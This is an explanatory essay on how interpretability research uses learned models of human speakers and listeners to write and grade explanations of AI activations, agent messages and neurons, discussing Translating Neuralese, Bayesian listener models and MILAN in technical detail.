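# Learned models of human speakers and listeners as the standard for interpreting AI systems

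## Why a model is used in place of a human reader

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what the internal states, messages and decisions of an AI system mean. Many of its methods give results in ordinary words so that people can read them. These methods need some account of what people would call a thing and what they would take a description of it to imply. Researchers can get this account by asking people, but they often use a model trained or prompted to answer as a person would. That model is a *human proxy*, and the AI system under study is the *target model*.

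### What there is to read

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers, usually thousands long, called an *activation*. Later layers compute the output from these lists, so the lists must contain whatever the network has extracted from the text. But the numbers aren't labeled, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls the lists "opaque to a human reader".

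Researchers also study smaller pieces, called units. A neuron is a unit built into the network. It is one entry in one of the network's lists, and it takes a new value for every token. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so much recent work is on features instead. Features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a far longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry in the longer list is one feature, and researchers hope it stands for one thing.

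An *explanation* is a text meant to describe what an activation, a unit, a message or a decision means. For example, one feature in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) is active on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat". A language model that had seen these and other phrases described the feature as marking prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or a reversal.

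A person might need five minutes to look through the examples for one feature of a sparse autoencoder and write a line describing it. But a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features. At that rate, describing a million would take about 83,000 hours, or some forty years of full-time work, and the descriptions would still need checking. Paulo and colleagues estimate that having a model write them costs $200 per million features. Earlier, in 2023, OpenAI had its model GPT-4 explain and score all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model, reasoning that inspection by hand does not scale. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes the procedure.

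Whole activations accumulate even faster, because every token of every conversation produces new ones. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente et al., 2026) describes a method that turns each activation into hundreds of tokens of text. A thousand-token conversation, read at a single layer, would produce several hundred thousand tokens of explanation.

Researchers use a proxy partly to save money, but also because training a model to write better explanations requires scoring every attempt while the training runs, and no panel of volunteers could keep up.

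### A speaker, a listener and a convention

Psychologists have long studied description with a two-player task called the reference game. A speaker sees which of several things is the target and sends a message, and a listener who does not know the target must pick it out. *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) describes an online version in which two people share a chat box and see three patches of colour. The screen marks one patch for the speaker only, the speaker types something like "the darker blue", and the listener clicks on a patch. How good a description is depends on the other patches. "Blue" is enough if they are red and green, but not if they are also blue.

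In some versions, the listener rebuilds the target from the message instead of choosing it from a set of candidates. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, calls the first game generative and the second discriminative. The generative score involves only the target and no other candidates, so a message can score well without ruling anything else out.

Neither game fixes in advance what the messages mean. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of meaning on this observation in his book *Convention* (1969), with Paul Revere as his example. The sexton of a Boston church knows whether the British troops will come by land or sea, and Revere has to organise the defence. One lantern for land and two for sea works, and the reverse works equally well if both men use it. *David Lewis on Convention*, by Lepore and Stone, gives the pair a payoff of 1 whenever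 Revere reads the lanterns by the sexton's code, whichever code that is, and 0 otherwise. On Lewis's account, the meaning of a lantern is only what the two men expect of each other, namely when the sexton will hang it and how Revere will respond.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the full general definition, which counts a regularity as a convention only if another regularity could have served in its place. Philosophers have attacked nearly every clause of it, and one difficulty matters for machines. Lewis assumes that users know things about one another and could have settled on a different code. That hardly describes honeybees, whose dances direct other bees to nectar, and it may not describe two networks trained to coordinate. Lepore and Stone think the coordination analysis is still useful for the bees, even if no individual bee has an alternative.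 Tyler Burge argued that a people who believe theirs is the only possible language still speak it by convention. This weaker notion of convention is enough for trained networks, where a message means what it does because speaker and listener use it in matching ways, and another matching pair of uses would have worked.

A second difficulty is that the account can't distinguish a report from an order. One lantern means "the British are coming by land" just as much as it means "prepare the land defences". Anyone who defines a message's meaning by its effect on a listener therefore has to choose between the belief and the action it produces. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) uses belief to translate the messages of trained agents into English.

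### From a speaker to a listener by Bayes' rule

Probabilities make talk of "use" exact. A *speaker* is a distribution p(message | state), which gives, for each state, how often each message follows. A *listener* runs the other way, p(state | message), or chooses an action on hearing the message. Whoever knows how speakers talk, and how common each state is beforehand, can work out what a message implies:

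p(state | message) = p(message | state) × p(state) / p(message)

The denominator is the numerator summed over all the states.

In a game with two chips, one dark and one light, speakers call the dark chip "blue" 90% of the time and the light chip "blue" 60% of the time. Each chip is the target equally often, so in 200 rounds listeners hear "blue" 90 times for the dark chip and 60 times for the light one. The dark chip is the target in 90 of those 150 rounds, so a listener who hears "blue" should give the dark chip a probability of 0.6.

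| Message | p(message given dark) | p(message given light) | p(dark given message) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6 |
| another word | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2 |

Speakers call the dark chip "blue" 90% of the time, but they also call the light chip "blue" 60% of the time, so hearing the word raises the listener's probability that the chip is dark only from 0.5 to 0.6. This increase depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so speakers who said "blue" 30% and 20% of the time would leave the listener with the same 0.6. A listener who has to click on a chip, and who picks dark on "blue" and light on anything else, will be right in 65% of rounds.

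The starting probabilities also matter. If the dark chip were the target in only one round out of five, its probability after the listener hears "blue" would be about 0.27, and the listener should choose the light one. Equal priors are a convenience, and *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) also uses them in its worked example.

The speaker's probabilities can come from counts of what people say or, as in the Rational Speech Act framework, from an assumption about how people choose their words. Monroe and colleagues illustrate the framework with three patches. "Blue" is true of the first and second, "teal" of the second only, and "dull" of the first and third. A speaker who favours informative words will call the first patch "blue" half the time, because "dull" is equally informative, but will call the second "blue" only a third of the time, because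 "teal" identifies it uniquely. A listener who hears "blue" then gives the first patch a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33), which happens to be 0.6 again. The listener favours the first patch, even though "blue" is equally true of both, because a speaker who meant the second would probably have said "teal".

Andreas and colleagues acknowledge that neither people nor trained agents generally compute these probabilities explicitly, and they rely on earlier findings that Bayes' rule can model both. For any particular set of messages, it remains an open question whether actual readers reach the conclusions the formula gives.

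### What the state encodes, what people say, what people conclude

In the chip game anyone can look at the chip. Nobody can look at an activation and see what it is about, and with the thing itself out of sight it is easy to run together three questions:

1. What does the target model's state encode?
2. What would a person say about it?
3. What would a person conclude from the explanation?

The answers can differ without anybody making a mistake. If the target is the light chip, a person describing it will probably say "blue", but a person who hears "blue" will probably conclude that the chip is dark.

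What an activation encodes is a fact about the network, but Anthropic concedes that nobody knows this fact, so nobody can check an explanation of the activation directly. Some claims in an explanation are easier to check than others. Denamganaï separates claims that can be checked against the input text ("the user asks about trademark compliance") from claims that can be checked only against the activation, and from claims about the processing as a whole, such as what the model is planning. A reader with the transcript can check the claims about the input, but oversight is mostly concerned with the claims about processing.

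What a person would say is harder to pin down than it looks, because people cannot describe a list of numbers, only the texts that go with it. This seems to work well enough for the feature about returning and retreating. It works badly for another feature that Paulo and colleagues found, which makes the model produce words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the texts that activate it. OpenAI also raised the possibility that some neurons represent concepts people have no words for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, go further and expect that even concepts which people and machines seem to share will turn out to differ on inspection. On their view, a neuron that tracks sentiment in film reviews probably departs in systematic ways from what people call sentiment, and researchers would do better to give its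 concept a new name. They take the difference between human and machine concepts as a premise, and they allow that a long enough description in existing words might capture any concept, but a method that produces one short line per unit has little room for such a description.

Different people can draw different conclusions from the same explanation. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) treats the machine and the human as two observers of the same data, each with a separate representation, who can communicate only if concepts with the same name have the same or nearly the same meaning for both. Human concepts vary with background and expertise, and a colour-blind reader may learn nothing from a word that distinguishes two colour chips for other readers. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) calls an explanation's faithfulness and its comprehensibility orthogonal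 concerns, since an accurate explanation can still mislead its readers and a clear one can be false.

Researchers can use a human proxy to answer the two questions about people, to the extent that it matches people, but not the question about encoding. Records of how people talk contain no information about the inside of the target model, so evidence about encoding has to come from the target model's activations or from how its output changes when someone alters them. A proxy can still be part of such a test. For instance, a simulator predicts a unit's activations from an explanation, and the researcher compares the predictions with the real values. The evidence about encoding comes from this comparison, and the proxy supplies only an interpretation of the explanation's wording.

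### The three jobs of a proxy, and "ground truth"

A model can stand in for a human speaker by writing descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model summarize text snippets, then used the summaries as the first training examples for their explanation-writing model. A model can also stand in for a listener by reading descriptions. Paulo and colleagues gave a second model an explanation and asked it to identify which texts activate the feature. Finally, a model can replace a human grader by comparing an explanation or answer with a reference and judging the result. One model can do more than one of these jobs, as in OpenAI's work on neurons, where GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and scored them.

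Whichever job the proxy does, its output tends to become the standard for every later step. Calling that standard "ground truth" implies both that the proxy answers as people would on these particular items and that people's answers settle the question. People's answers do settle what a sentence conveys to its readers, so the only doubt there is whether the proxy agrees with them. But even a perfect copy of a human reader couldn't settle what an activation encodes, because human readers don't know that themselves.

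Some social scientists now use language models in place of survey respondents and experimental subjects, so they too have to ask how well models agree with people. A common way to justify the substitution is to show that a model and people agree in one setting and then treat them as interchangeable in a related one. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that, even under optimistic conditions, this cannot guarantee that the model's answers are free of systematic bias. They propose collecting some human answers alongside the model's and correcting statistically for the difference, under assumptions that the researcher has to state and defend. The same argument applies to a proxy that reads explanations. Its agreement with people about descriptions of colours is weak evidence that it will read a sentence on deception or planning as they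 do, and getting better evidence requires asking some people.

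## Translating agents' messages by matching listeners' beliefs

Andreas and colleagues studied neural networks that learn to cooperate by sending each other messages. In one of their games, two cars have to cross the same intersection without colliding, and neither driver can see the other. At every step, the network driving each car sends the other a list of 64 numbers. Training rewards the pair for getting both cars to their goals but doesn't specify what the numbers mean. They might encode exact coordinates, or only signal when a car enters or leaves the intersection. *Translating Neuralese* tries to find out by translating the numbers into English. It uses a learned model of how people talk to write the translations and a learned model of how people listen to grade them.

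### Why shared situations are not enough

Translation systems for human languages usually learn from parallel text, in which the same content appears in both languages. Neuralese has no parallel text, because nobody speaks both it and English. A researcher could create some by putting a person and an agent in the same situation and recording the message each sends, but the two messages may have different meanings.

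Suppose the agent sends a certain vector only when its car is in the intersection. People in the intersection say "going" 70% of the time and "in intersection" 30% of the time, and people elsewhere also say "going" 70% of the time. "Going" is the phrase that most often occurs with the vector, but a listener who hears it learns nothing about where the car is. Andreas and colleagues gave a more obvious example in a talk on the work. One speaker responds to a difficult formula with "not sure" and another responds with "yes". A translator that matches messages by situation would treat the two answers as synonyms.

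They instead count a vector and a phrase as translations of each other if a listener would form the same beliefs on receiving either one. By this criterion, the vector in the driving example means "in intersection", even though people usually say something else in that situation.

### From transcripts to a translation

The method starts with a speaker model for each language, p(z | x_a), where z is a message and x_a is what the speaker observes. In the driving game, x_a is the car's position, orientation and goal, along with the map's identity.

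The human speaker model is a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It takes an observation and assigns a probability to each phrase on a fixed list. The researchers trained it to maximize the probability of the phrases people used. For a game about colours, the list held every word that occurred at least five times in the data. For a game about birds, it held the 50 most frequent two-word phrases, and for driving, it held every message people sent more than three times.

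The agents also have a memory, so their messages can depend on earlier steps. To avoid averaging over memories, the researchers trained a second small network to imitate the agents' messages without access to the memory. They also added random noise to the messages during training, which helps spread probability smoothly over similar vectors.

Bayes' rule then turns each speaker model into a belief, as it did for the two chips. The one addition is x_b, the listener's own observation, which may already rule out some of the states the speaker could be in:

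β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) × p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x_a′) × p(x_a′, x_b)

Here x_a′ runs over the speaker's possible states. β is a distribution over states of the game whether z is a phrase or a vector, so the β for a phrase can be compared directly with the β for a vector.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

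KL(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(x_a) × log [β(x_a) / β′(x_a)]

The translation score q(z, z′) is the expected KL divergence between β(z, x_b) and β(z′, x_b) over the situations in which the two messages occur. The translation of a vector is the phrase with the lowest score.

In the chip game, "blue" gave the dark chip a probability of 0.6 and any other word gave it 0.2. If an agent's vector gives the dark chip 0.8, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09, for "blue" and about 0.83 for any other word. "Blue" is the translation because its divergence is lower, although it leaves a person less certain than the vector leaves the agent.

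The divergence is also asymmetric. It is moderate for a phrase that is vaguer than the vector but infinite for one that rules out a state the vector allows, so the method selects vague translations over wrong ones.

Most games have far too many states for exact sums, so the algorithm works from samples:

1. Draw pairs of observations (x_a, x_b) from the game.
2. For each pair, draw some distractors, which are other states the speaker could have been in given what the listener sees.
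3. For each phrase on the list, weight each pair by p(z | x_a) × p(z′ | x_a), the probability that the agent would send the vector there and a person would say the phrase.
4. Compute the divergence over the true state and its distractors, and average it with those weights.
5. Return the phrase with the lowest average.

The same steps translate English into neuralese, with the source and the candidates swapped. Step 1 requires sampling states of the game, which is easy when the researchers built the game. Step 3 gives no weight to contexts where people never use a phrase, so those contexts do not count against the phrase even if the agent sends the vector in them.

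### Translating for belief and translating for behaviour

The score does not include the listener's action, u_b. Andreas and colleagues call a definition of a message's meaning *semantic* if it uses the belief the message produces in the listener, p(x_a | z, x_b), and *pragmatic* if it uses the listener's action, p(u_b | z, x_b). They use an example with three shapes and two languages to show that the two definitions can require opposite translations.

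| Shape | Size | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | large | "square" | "few" |
| Hexagon | large | "hexagon" | "many" |
| Circle | small | "circle" | "many" |

The speaker sees one shape, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. Speakers of the first language can always succeed, but speakers of the second can succeed at most two times out of three, because "many" covers one large shape and one small one.

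A translator has to put "hexagon" into the second language. "Many" is as close to the truth as the language allows, but it leaves the listener undecided between the hexagon and the circle, and so guessing at the lever. "Few" makes the listener falsely certain that the shape is a square but guarantees the correct lever, so a translator meant to produce the right action must, as the paper puts it, "lie".

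If the aim were only to get people and machines to work together, a false message that led people to the right action would be the better translation. Andreas and colleagues match beliefs instead because they also want users to learn what the system represents. This seems clearly right for interpretability, since an overseer who takes the correct action for a false reason has learned something false about the system.

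More recent experiments show that agents can coordinate successfully without giving their signals the same meanings. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents play a signalling game with two states and two actions, in which neither agent could observe the other's surroundings. After 10,000 rounds, the pairs were earning the maximum reward. Yet the sender, on receiving its own signal, would have chosen the same action as the receiver in only about half of the rounds. This is possible because each agent's way of sending only has to fit the other's way of receiving, so a pair can use one code in one direction and the opposite code in the other.

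The problem appeared when a third agent joined and rewards settled at 80% of the maximum. When three agents all played with one another from the start, in 98% of rounds the receiver did what the sender would have done. Andreas and colleagues assume that both players follow the same policy, which rules out such split codes.

### What the two propositions guarantee

Andreas and colleagues then ask how much reward agents can lose when messages are translated by matching beliefs. Their first proposition concerns a simplified game in which a speaker sends one message, a listener takes one action, and the reward lies between 0 and 1. The listener chooses the action with the highest expected reward under the belief β. If every message has a translation with a score of at most D, then a listener who receives translations earns, on average, at most √(2D) less than a listener who shares the speaker's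 language.

The proof uses the total variation distance between the two beliefs, δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of states. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least 2δ², so the average of 2δ² over contexts is at most D. By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the average δ is at most √(D/2).

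The rest of the proof uses the fact that the expected value of any reward between 0 and 1 changes by at most δ when one belief replaces the other. The expected reward of the native listener's action is therefore at most δ lower under the translated belief than under the original. The translated listener chooses an action whose expected reward under the translated belief is at least as high. That action's expected reward falls by at most another δ under the original belief. The total loss is at most 2δ, which is at most √(2D) because δ is at most √(D/2).

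The guarantee is weak in practice. Rewards cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules out nothing once D reaches 0.5, and guaranteeing a loss of at most a tenth of the maximum reward requires a D of 0.005 or less. In the shapes game, the score for rendering "hexagon" as "many" is log 2, or 0.69, which gives a bound of 1.18, while the actual loss is one third. In the chip example, a score of 0.09 gives a bound of 0.43, but the actual loss is zero because the agent's listener and the person who hears "blue" both choose the dark chip.

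The proof also has a gap. Its final step averages δ over p(x_b), the distribution of the listener's contexts in the game, whereas q averages over p(x_b | z, z′), the contexts in which both messages are likely. The bound follows if the two distributions are the same, for example because the listener's observation is independent of the messages, but the paper does not state this condition. The proposition also assumes that a human listener forms the belief that Bayes' rule derives from how people talk, which matters more for interpretability. If the speaker model is wrong about how people talk, or if people draw other conclusions, a low score guarantees nothing about them.

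The second proposition concerns people playing the same game in different ways. Some drivers give their location in absolute terms and others relative to something else, and some people distinguish colours by lightness and others by hue. Suppose that no two human strategies share a message, and that one strategy's messages match the agent's exactly, with a score of zero, while all other messages score above zero. Then the method translates every vector into a message from the matching strategy, even if few people use that strategy.

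This follows immediately from the definition of q and generalizes the "in intersection" example, where matching by situation chose the most common phrase. Andreas and colleagues add that the strategies need not be entirely separate, as long as they do not overlap in any given state, though the translation may then mix strategies depending on context. The proposition assumes that some human strategy matches the agent's. If none does, the algorithm still returns the phrase with the lowest score.

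### The experiments

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on a colour game, a bird game and a driving game. The first two are reference games with two candidates, and their human messages came from existing collections of colour names and bird descriptions. For the driving game, the researchers paid pairs of online workers to play in simulated fog, sending messages of one to three words. They collected 382 games on five road layouts and held out 100 for testing.

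The main test measures belief by giving a listener a translated message and two possible states, and asking which one the speaker was in. The researchers ran this test on the translated messages with a "model human" listener rather than with people. The model is a regression, fitted to the human data, that scores how well a sentence goes with a state. It treats a sentence as a bag of words, registering which words occur but not their order. They report that this listener matched real people's judgments 83% of the time on colours and 77% on both birds and driving.

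The table gives the share of correct guesses. "Direct" is translation by shared situation, and choosing a translation at random scores 0.50 everywhere.

| Speaker and listener | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent, no translation | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Person to model human, no translation | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Agent to model human, direct | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Agent to model human, belief | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
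| Person to agent, direct | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Person to agent, belief | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Belief matching beats direct translation in every game and in both directions. In the colour and bird games, the model human interprets translated neuralese about as well as it interprets messages from people. The driving game is much harder. The model human identifies the state 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translation and 85% for the agents themselves, so translation into English loses most of what the agents tell each other about their states.

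The researchers also tested behaviour in the driving game by replaying a recorded human game and letting an agent drive the other car using translations of the person's messages. Belief matching earned an average reward of 1.54, compared with 1.49 for direct translation, 1.35 for random translation and 1.93 for two agents playing together. Belief matching and direct translation each completed 67% of games. The experiment tested only translation into neuralese, because the recorded player could not respond to messages translated out of it.

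With colours, the model human did slightly better on translated neuralese (0.86) than on human messages (0.83). Andreas and colleagues conclude that the agent had found a more effective strategy than the people in the data, and that translation preserved it. The translator may also explain part of the difference, because it searches the whole list for a word that produces the right belief, whereas people often use a familiar word that fits both colours.

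### One set of transcripts, two models of people

This work uses a model of human speakers to choose translations and a model of human listeners to evaluate them. The two models have different designs, but both learned from the same kind of human data, so they can share mistakes. Suppose that four drivers happened to type "proceed" on one road layout. Four uses are enough to put the word on the list, and both models could learn that it indicates that layout. The translator would then use "proceed" to convey the layout, the listener model would guess correctly, and the score would go up, although no outside reader would understand the word that way.

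The agreement rates are the only protection against this, and they are hard to interpret. The rates of 83%, 77% and 77% are identical to the model human's accuracy on messages from human speakers, in the second row of the table, which suggests that they may be the same measurement. If so, "agreement" means that the model recovered the state a person was describing, and the experiments never compared the model's guess with a human listener's guess about the same message. Even if the rates do compare the model with human listeners, they cover only phrases that people chose. The translator chooses phrases by another rule and may pair them with states in ways that people never did, so a real driver might do noticeably better or worse than 57%.

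### Where the method breaks, and later repairs

The phrase list limits what the method can find. For one pair of birds, the best translations of the agent's message were "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown" for one target, and "small brown", "light brown" and "dark brown" for the other. Andreas and colleagues take these as signs that the agent relies on coarse attributes such as size and colour. But the list consisted of the 50 most common two-word phrases in descriptions of birds. If the agent had relied on, say, the texture of the background, the method would still have picked a translation from this list. A high q for the best match gives some warning of a poor translation, so a researcher should check q as well as the winning phrase.

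The bag-of-words listener is similarly limited because it ignores word order, so it treats "left to top", one of the translations for driving, the same as "top to left". Since β covers only the speaker's present observation, the comparison also excludes anything a message conveys about past events or plans, unless that information correlates with the present state.

*Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (Andreas and Klein, 2017) used a game in which the speaker has to pick out a subset of up to 20 objects, and a collection of human descriptions, each paired with a logical formula. A formula for "all green objects that are not a triangle" can be applied to any scene. The agent's message is a vector, which can also be applied to a new scene by giving it to the agent's own listener network along with the new objects. Any two successful speakers would agree in the original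 scene, whatever they meant, so the researchers compared the human and agent messages in other scenes.

Vectors and human descriptions agreed on 92% of individual objects, but they agreed on every object in every sampled scene in only 35% of comparisons. The researchers also found a single linear transformation that approximately negated a vector's meaning. The transformed vectors agreed with the negated formula on 97% of individual objects, and on every object in every scene in 45% of comparisons. The approach uses formulas in place of a learned model of a human listener, and it treats meanings as having parts. However, somebody has to write a formula for every description.

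Other researchers replaced the list with systems that can write any sentence. In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) paired agents' messages about images with captions that people had written for the same images, and trained a translation model on the pairs. They did this to measure how close the agents' code is to human language. The measure worked well, correlating at 0.83 with how much the agents' messages helped in training a model of Hebrew. But as a way of finding out what a message means, the method returns to matching by situation, since it pairs a caption that describes an image with a message that only has to distinguish that image from the others on offer.

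Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, trained a translation system without paired examples, using a collection of agents' messages and a separate collection of English captions. They list the 2017 method among those that need parallel data, but it requires only knowledge of how both kinds of speaker behave in a common set of states. The translations scored between 6 and 9 against human captions on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. Messages from untrained agents scored below 0.1, and the same system scored 5.65 on Chinese captions, so the agents' messages contain something translatable.

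The translator's fluency can introduce errors that a fixed list avoids. One translation described the contents of an image and then added "and a mouse", though the image had no mouse. Such a *confabulation*, a fluent but false description, comes from patterns the translator learned from English and not from the message. Levy and colleagues also suspect that agents who have to tell one giraffe from another rely on camera angle, background and object size, which a caption may well omit. A translator's success on particular images with one pair of agents did not predict its success on the same images with another pair trained from a different random start, which suggests that each pair develops its own code.

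Even when the researcher knows the right answer, it is hard to say why a translation fails, because a weak translator and a message that means more than its English label would both lower the score. *Neural Babel* (UniReps) describes a speaker and listener that picked out objects by simple rules, such as "red and circle", with 99.6% accuracy. A separate network, trained on the speaker's message vectors and the correct rules, recovered the full rule only 38% of the time. Some of the errors were grammatical, since only 61% of the network's outputs were meaningful rules. Of those, 71% selected the right objects. But vectors for the same rule also differed a good deal from scene to scene, and *Neural Babel* suggests that they carry additional information, perhaps about how many objects the rule selects.

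In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) avoided the need for translation by training agents to describe their observations in a human-defined language from the start. These agents outperformed agents with invented codes and coped better with new partners. This is a good reason to build agents that way, but the method doesn't help translate the messages of a system that already has its own code.

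For such systems, *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes showing a large language model examples of agents' behaviour and the states of their environment, then asking it to describe the code in readable terms. For more complex codes, it suggests training a dedicated language model on the agents' messages mixed with human text. Either method would remove the phrase list and the bag of words. Either would also replace a 128-unit network, whose assumptions about people fit into a table of phrase probabilities, with a human proxy whose assumptions are much harder to inspect.

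## Learning how people describe what a network unit responds to

The human speaker model in *Translating Neuralese* chose from a fixed list of phrases. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) replaced the list with a model that writes its own sentences, and used it to describe neurons in image-processing networks. The method, MILAN, is now mostly of historical interest because researchers usually ask a general-purpose language model for the description. But Hernandez and colleagues also paid people to write the same kind of description as the model, so they could measure how much the learned speaker's descriptions differ from those of real speakers.

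### From image regions to a sentence

Most neurons in these networks compute a value for each part of an image, so researchers can mark the regions a neuron responds to. MILAN represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the most active regions highlighted. This set of regions is written E.

Hernandez and colleagues showed the highlighted regions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to summarize everything inside the regions in one sentence. Three workers described each neuron, at eight cents per description. The dataset has about 60,000 descriptions of some 20,000 neurons in seven networks that classify images, generate them, or learn from them without labels.

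Two models learn from this set. A captioning network estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person shown the regions would write the description d. A language model trained only on the text of the descriptions estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d about any neuron at all. MILAN scores a description by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the regions:

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

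One neuron in the paper responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. The table below shows how three candidate descriptions of it might score, using invented probabilities. The last column multiplies log p(d) by 0.2 before subtracting it.

| Description | p(d given E) | p(d) | PMI | Weighted PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.69 | −1.70 |
| "grass near animals" | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 4.61 | −1.48 |
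| "grass animals near" | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | −4.14 |

A captioner alone would choose "animals", the description people are most likely to write. But people write "animals" about many neurons, so it is only twice as common for these regions as for neurons in general, while "grass near animals" is 100 times as common. Subtracting log p(d) favors descriptions that are unusually common for these regions, so "grass near animals" scores higher than "animals".

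Full subtraction also rewards phrases that are rare only because they are bad English. Hernandez and colleagues found that it produced clumsy descriptions, so they used the weight of 0.2 and considered only the 50 candidates returned by a search of the captioner's likely sentences. With that weight, a phrase 100 times rarer than a generic one can outscore it only if the generic phrase is less than about 2.5 times as likely as the rarer one given the regions.

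By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(d | E) / p(d) equals p(E | d) / p(E), and p(E) is the same for every description. Full PMI, with a weight of one, therefore selects the description that would lead a Bayesian listener to give these regions the highest probability, while a weight of zero selects the description a speaker would most probably give. MILAN uses a weight of 0.2, so it mostly favors what people would say, with a small correction for what listeners would conclude.

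### How closely the captioner matches people

The researchers compared MILAN's descriptions with human ones using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in wording, with some credit for paraphrase. When they trained MILAN on all but one of the networks, it scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on the held-out network's neurons. The captioner without the subtraction scored 0.27 to 0.34, and NetDissect, an earlier method that picks a label from a fixed vocabulary, scored 0.21 to 0.25.

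MILAN also transferred to architectures it wasn't trained on. It scored 0.28 when trained on AlexNet and tested on the much deeper ResNet-152, and 0.35 the other way around. When trained on convolutional networks and tested on a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, it scored 0.34.

Though these scores look low, they are higher than the annotators' average agreement with one another, which was between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the network. A model trained on many descriptions tends to produce typical wording, which is closer to most people's wording than two individuals' wordings are to each other. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether a description is correct. For one neuron, the three workers wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes", and each phrase leads to a different prediction about which new images would activate the neuron.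 Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check and say the real test is whether the descriptions are useful.

### Searching a network for faces and text

Faces in some image collections are blurred to protect privacy. The researchers ran MILAN on 12 networks trained on blurred photographs, and on their counterparts trained on the original photographs, to find out whether networks still learn to detect faces when the faces are blurred. They searched the descriptions for words such as "face" and "nose", then looked at the matching neurons themselves. They found 213 face neurons in the networks trained on the originals and 142 in those trained on blurred photographs, including several that responded mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces. The manual check should have removed most false alarms, but the search would have missed a face neuron that MILAN described as "round objects".

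The researchers also trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct class name printed in a corner, then tested it on photographs with random class names. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, or by 3.1 when the researchers chose the number of deletions without using the misleading images. Using the same procedure without the descriptions to select neurons raised it by less than one point. This result is better evidence about what the neurons encode than any BERTScore, because it depends on how the network behaves without them.

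### What the describer brings along

MILAN learned its vocabulary from its annotators but uses only part of it. The annotators used about 4,600 different words and averaged 4.5 words per description. On held-out neurons, MILAN used about 1,000 different words and averaged 2.7 per description, and adjectives made up 19.8% of its words, compared with 9.4% of the annotators'. MILAN described unfamiliar content vaguely or wrongly. It described a neuron that a person said responded to "sea life" as "similar color patterns", and one that responded to a mixture of animals, food and instruments as "noodle dishes".

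Annotators also tend to name objects. Nouns made up between 37% and 56% of their words, depending on the layer, although this is weak evidence because even "long, thin objects" contains a noun. The instructions probably matter more, because a worker asked to summarize everything in the regions can correctly answer "chains, poles and animals" without mentioning the shape they share, and the captioner learns to do the same. But shapes, textures and spatial relations may be exactly what the network relies on. In a ResNet-18, deleting neurons that MILAN described with many adjectives or prepositions reduced accuracy faster than deleting random neurons or those described with many nouns.

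Another bias comes from showing the describer only the strongest responses. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured how well a neuron's activation correlates with the presence of the described concept across all images in a test collection. In an automated first round, in which an image-and-text model judged whether each concept was present, MILAN came last of eight methods that give one concept per neuron. Its correlations were 0.09 on a ResNet-50 and 0.02 on a vision transformer, compared with 0.24 and 0.30 for the best method. The transformer result is partly unfair to MILAN, because the neurons tested in that model have no regions to highlight.

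Features of language models have the same problem. In a LessWrong forum post, Parkhamchuk and Payne report that a feature's strongest activations often suggest a clean pattern, while the weaker ones, over 98% of the total, are much noisier. They also checked 50 explanations that a language model had written from activating examples, and found seven that described a pattern in the input although the feature appeared to be about what the model would write next.

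Finally, a speaker trained to imitate existing descriptions has trouble describing anything that lacks a common name. Hewitt and colleagues taught a language model a new word that controls the length of its answers, but a speaker trained by imitation is unlikely to invent such a word. It will use the nearest familiar phrase instead, and may use the same phrase for many different units.

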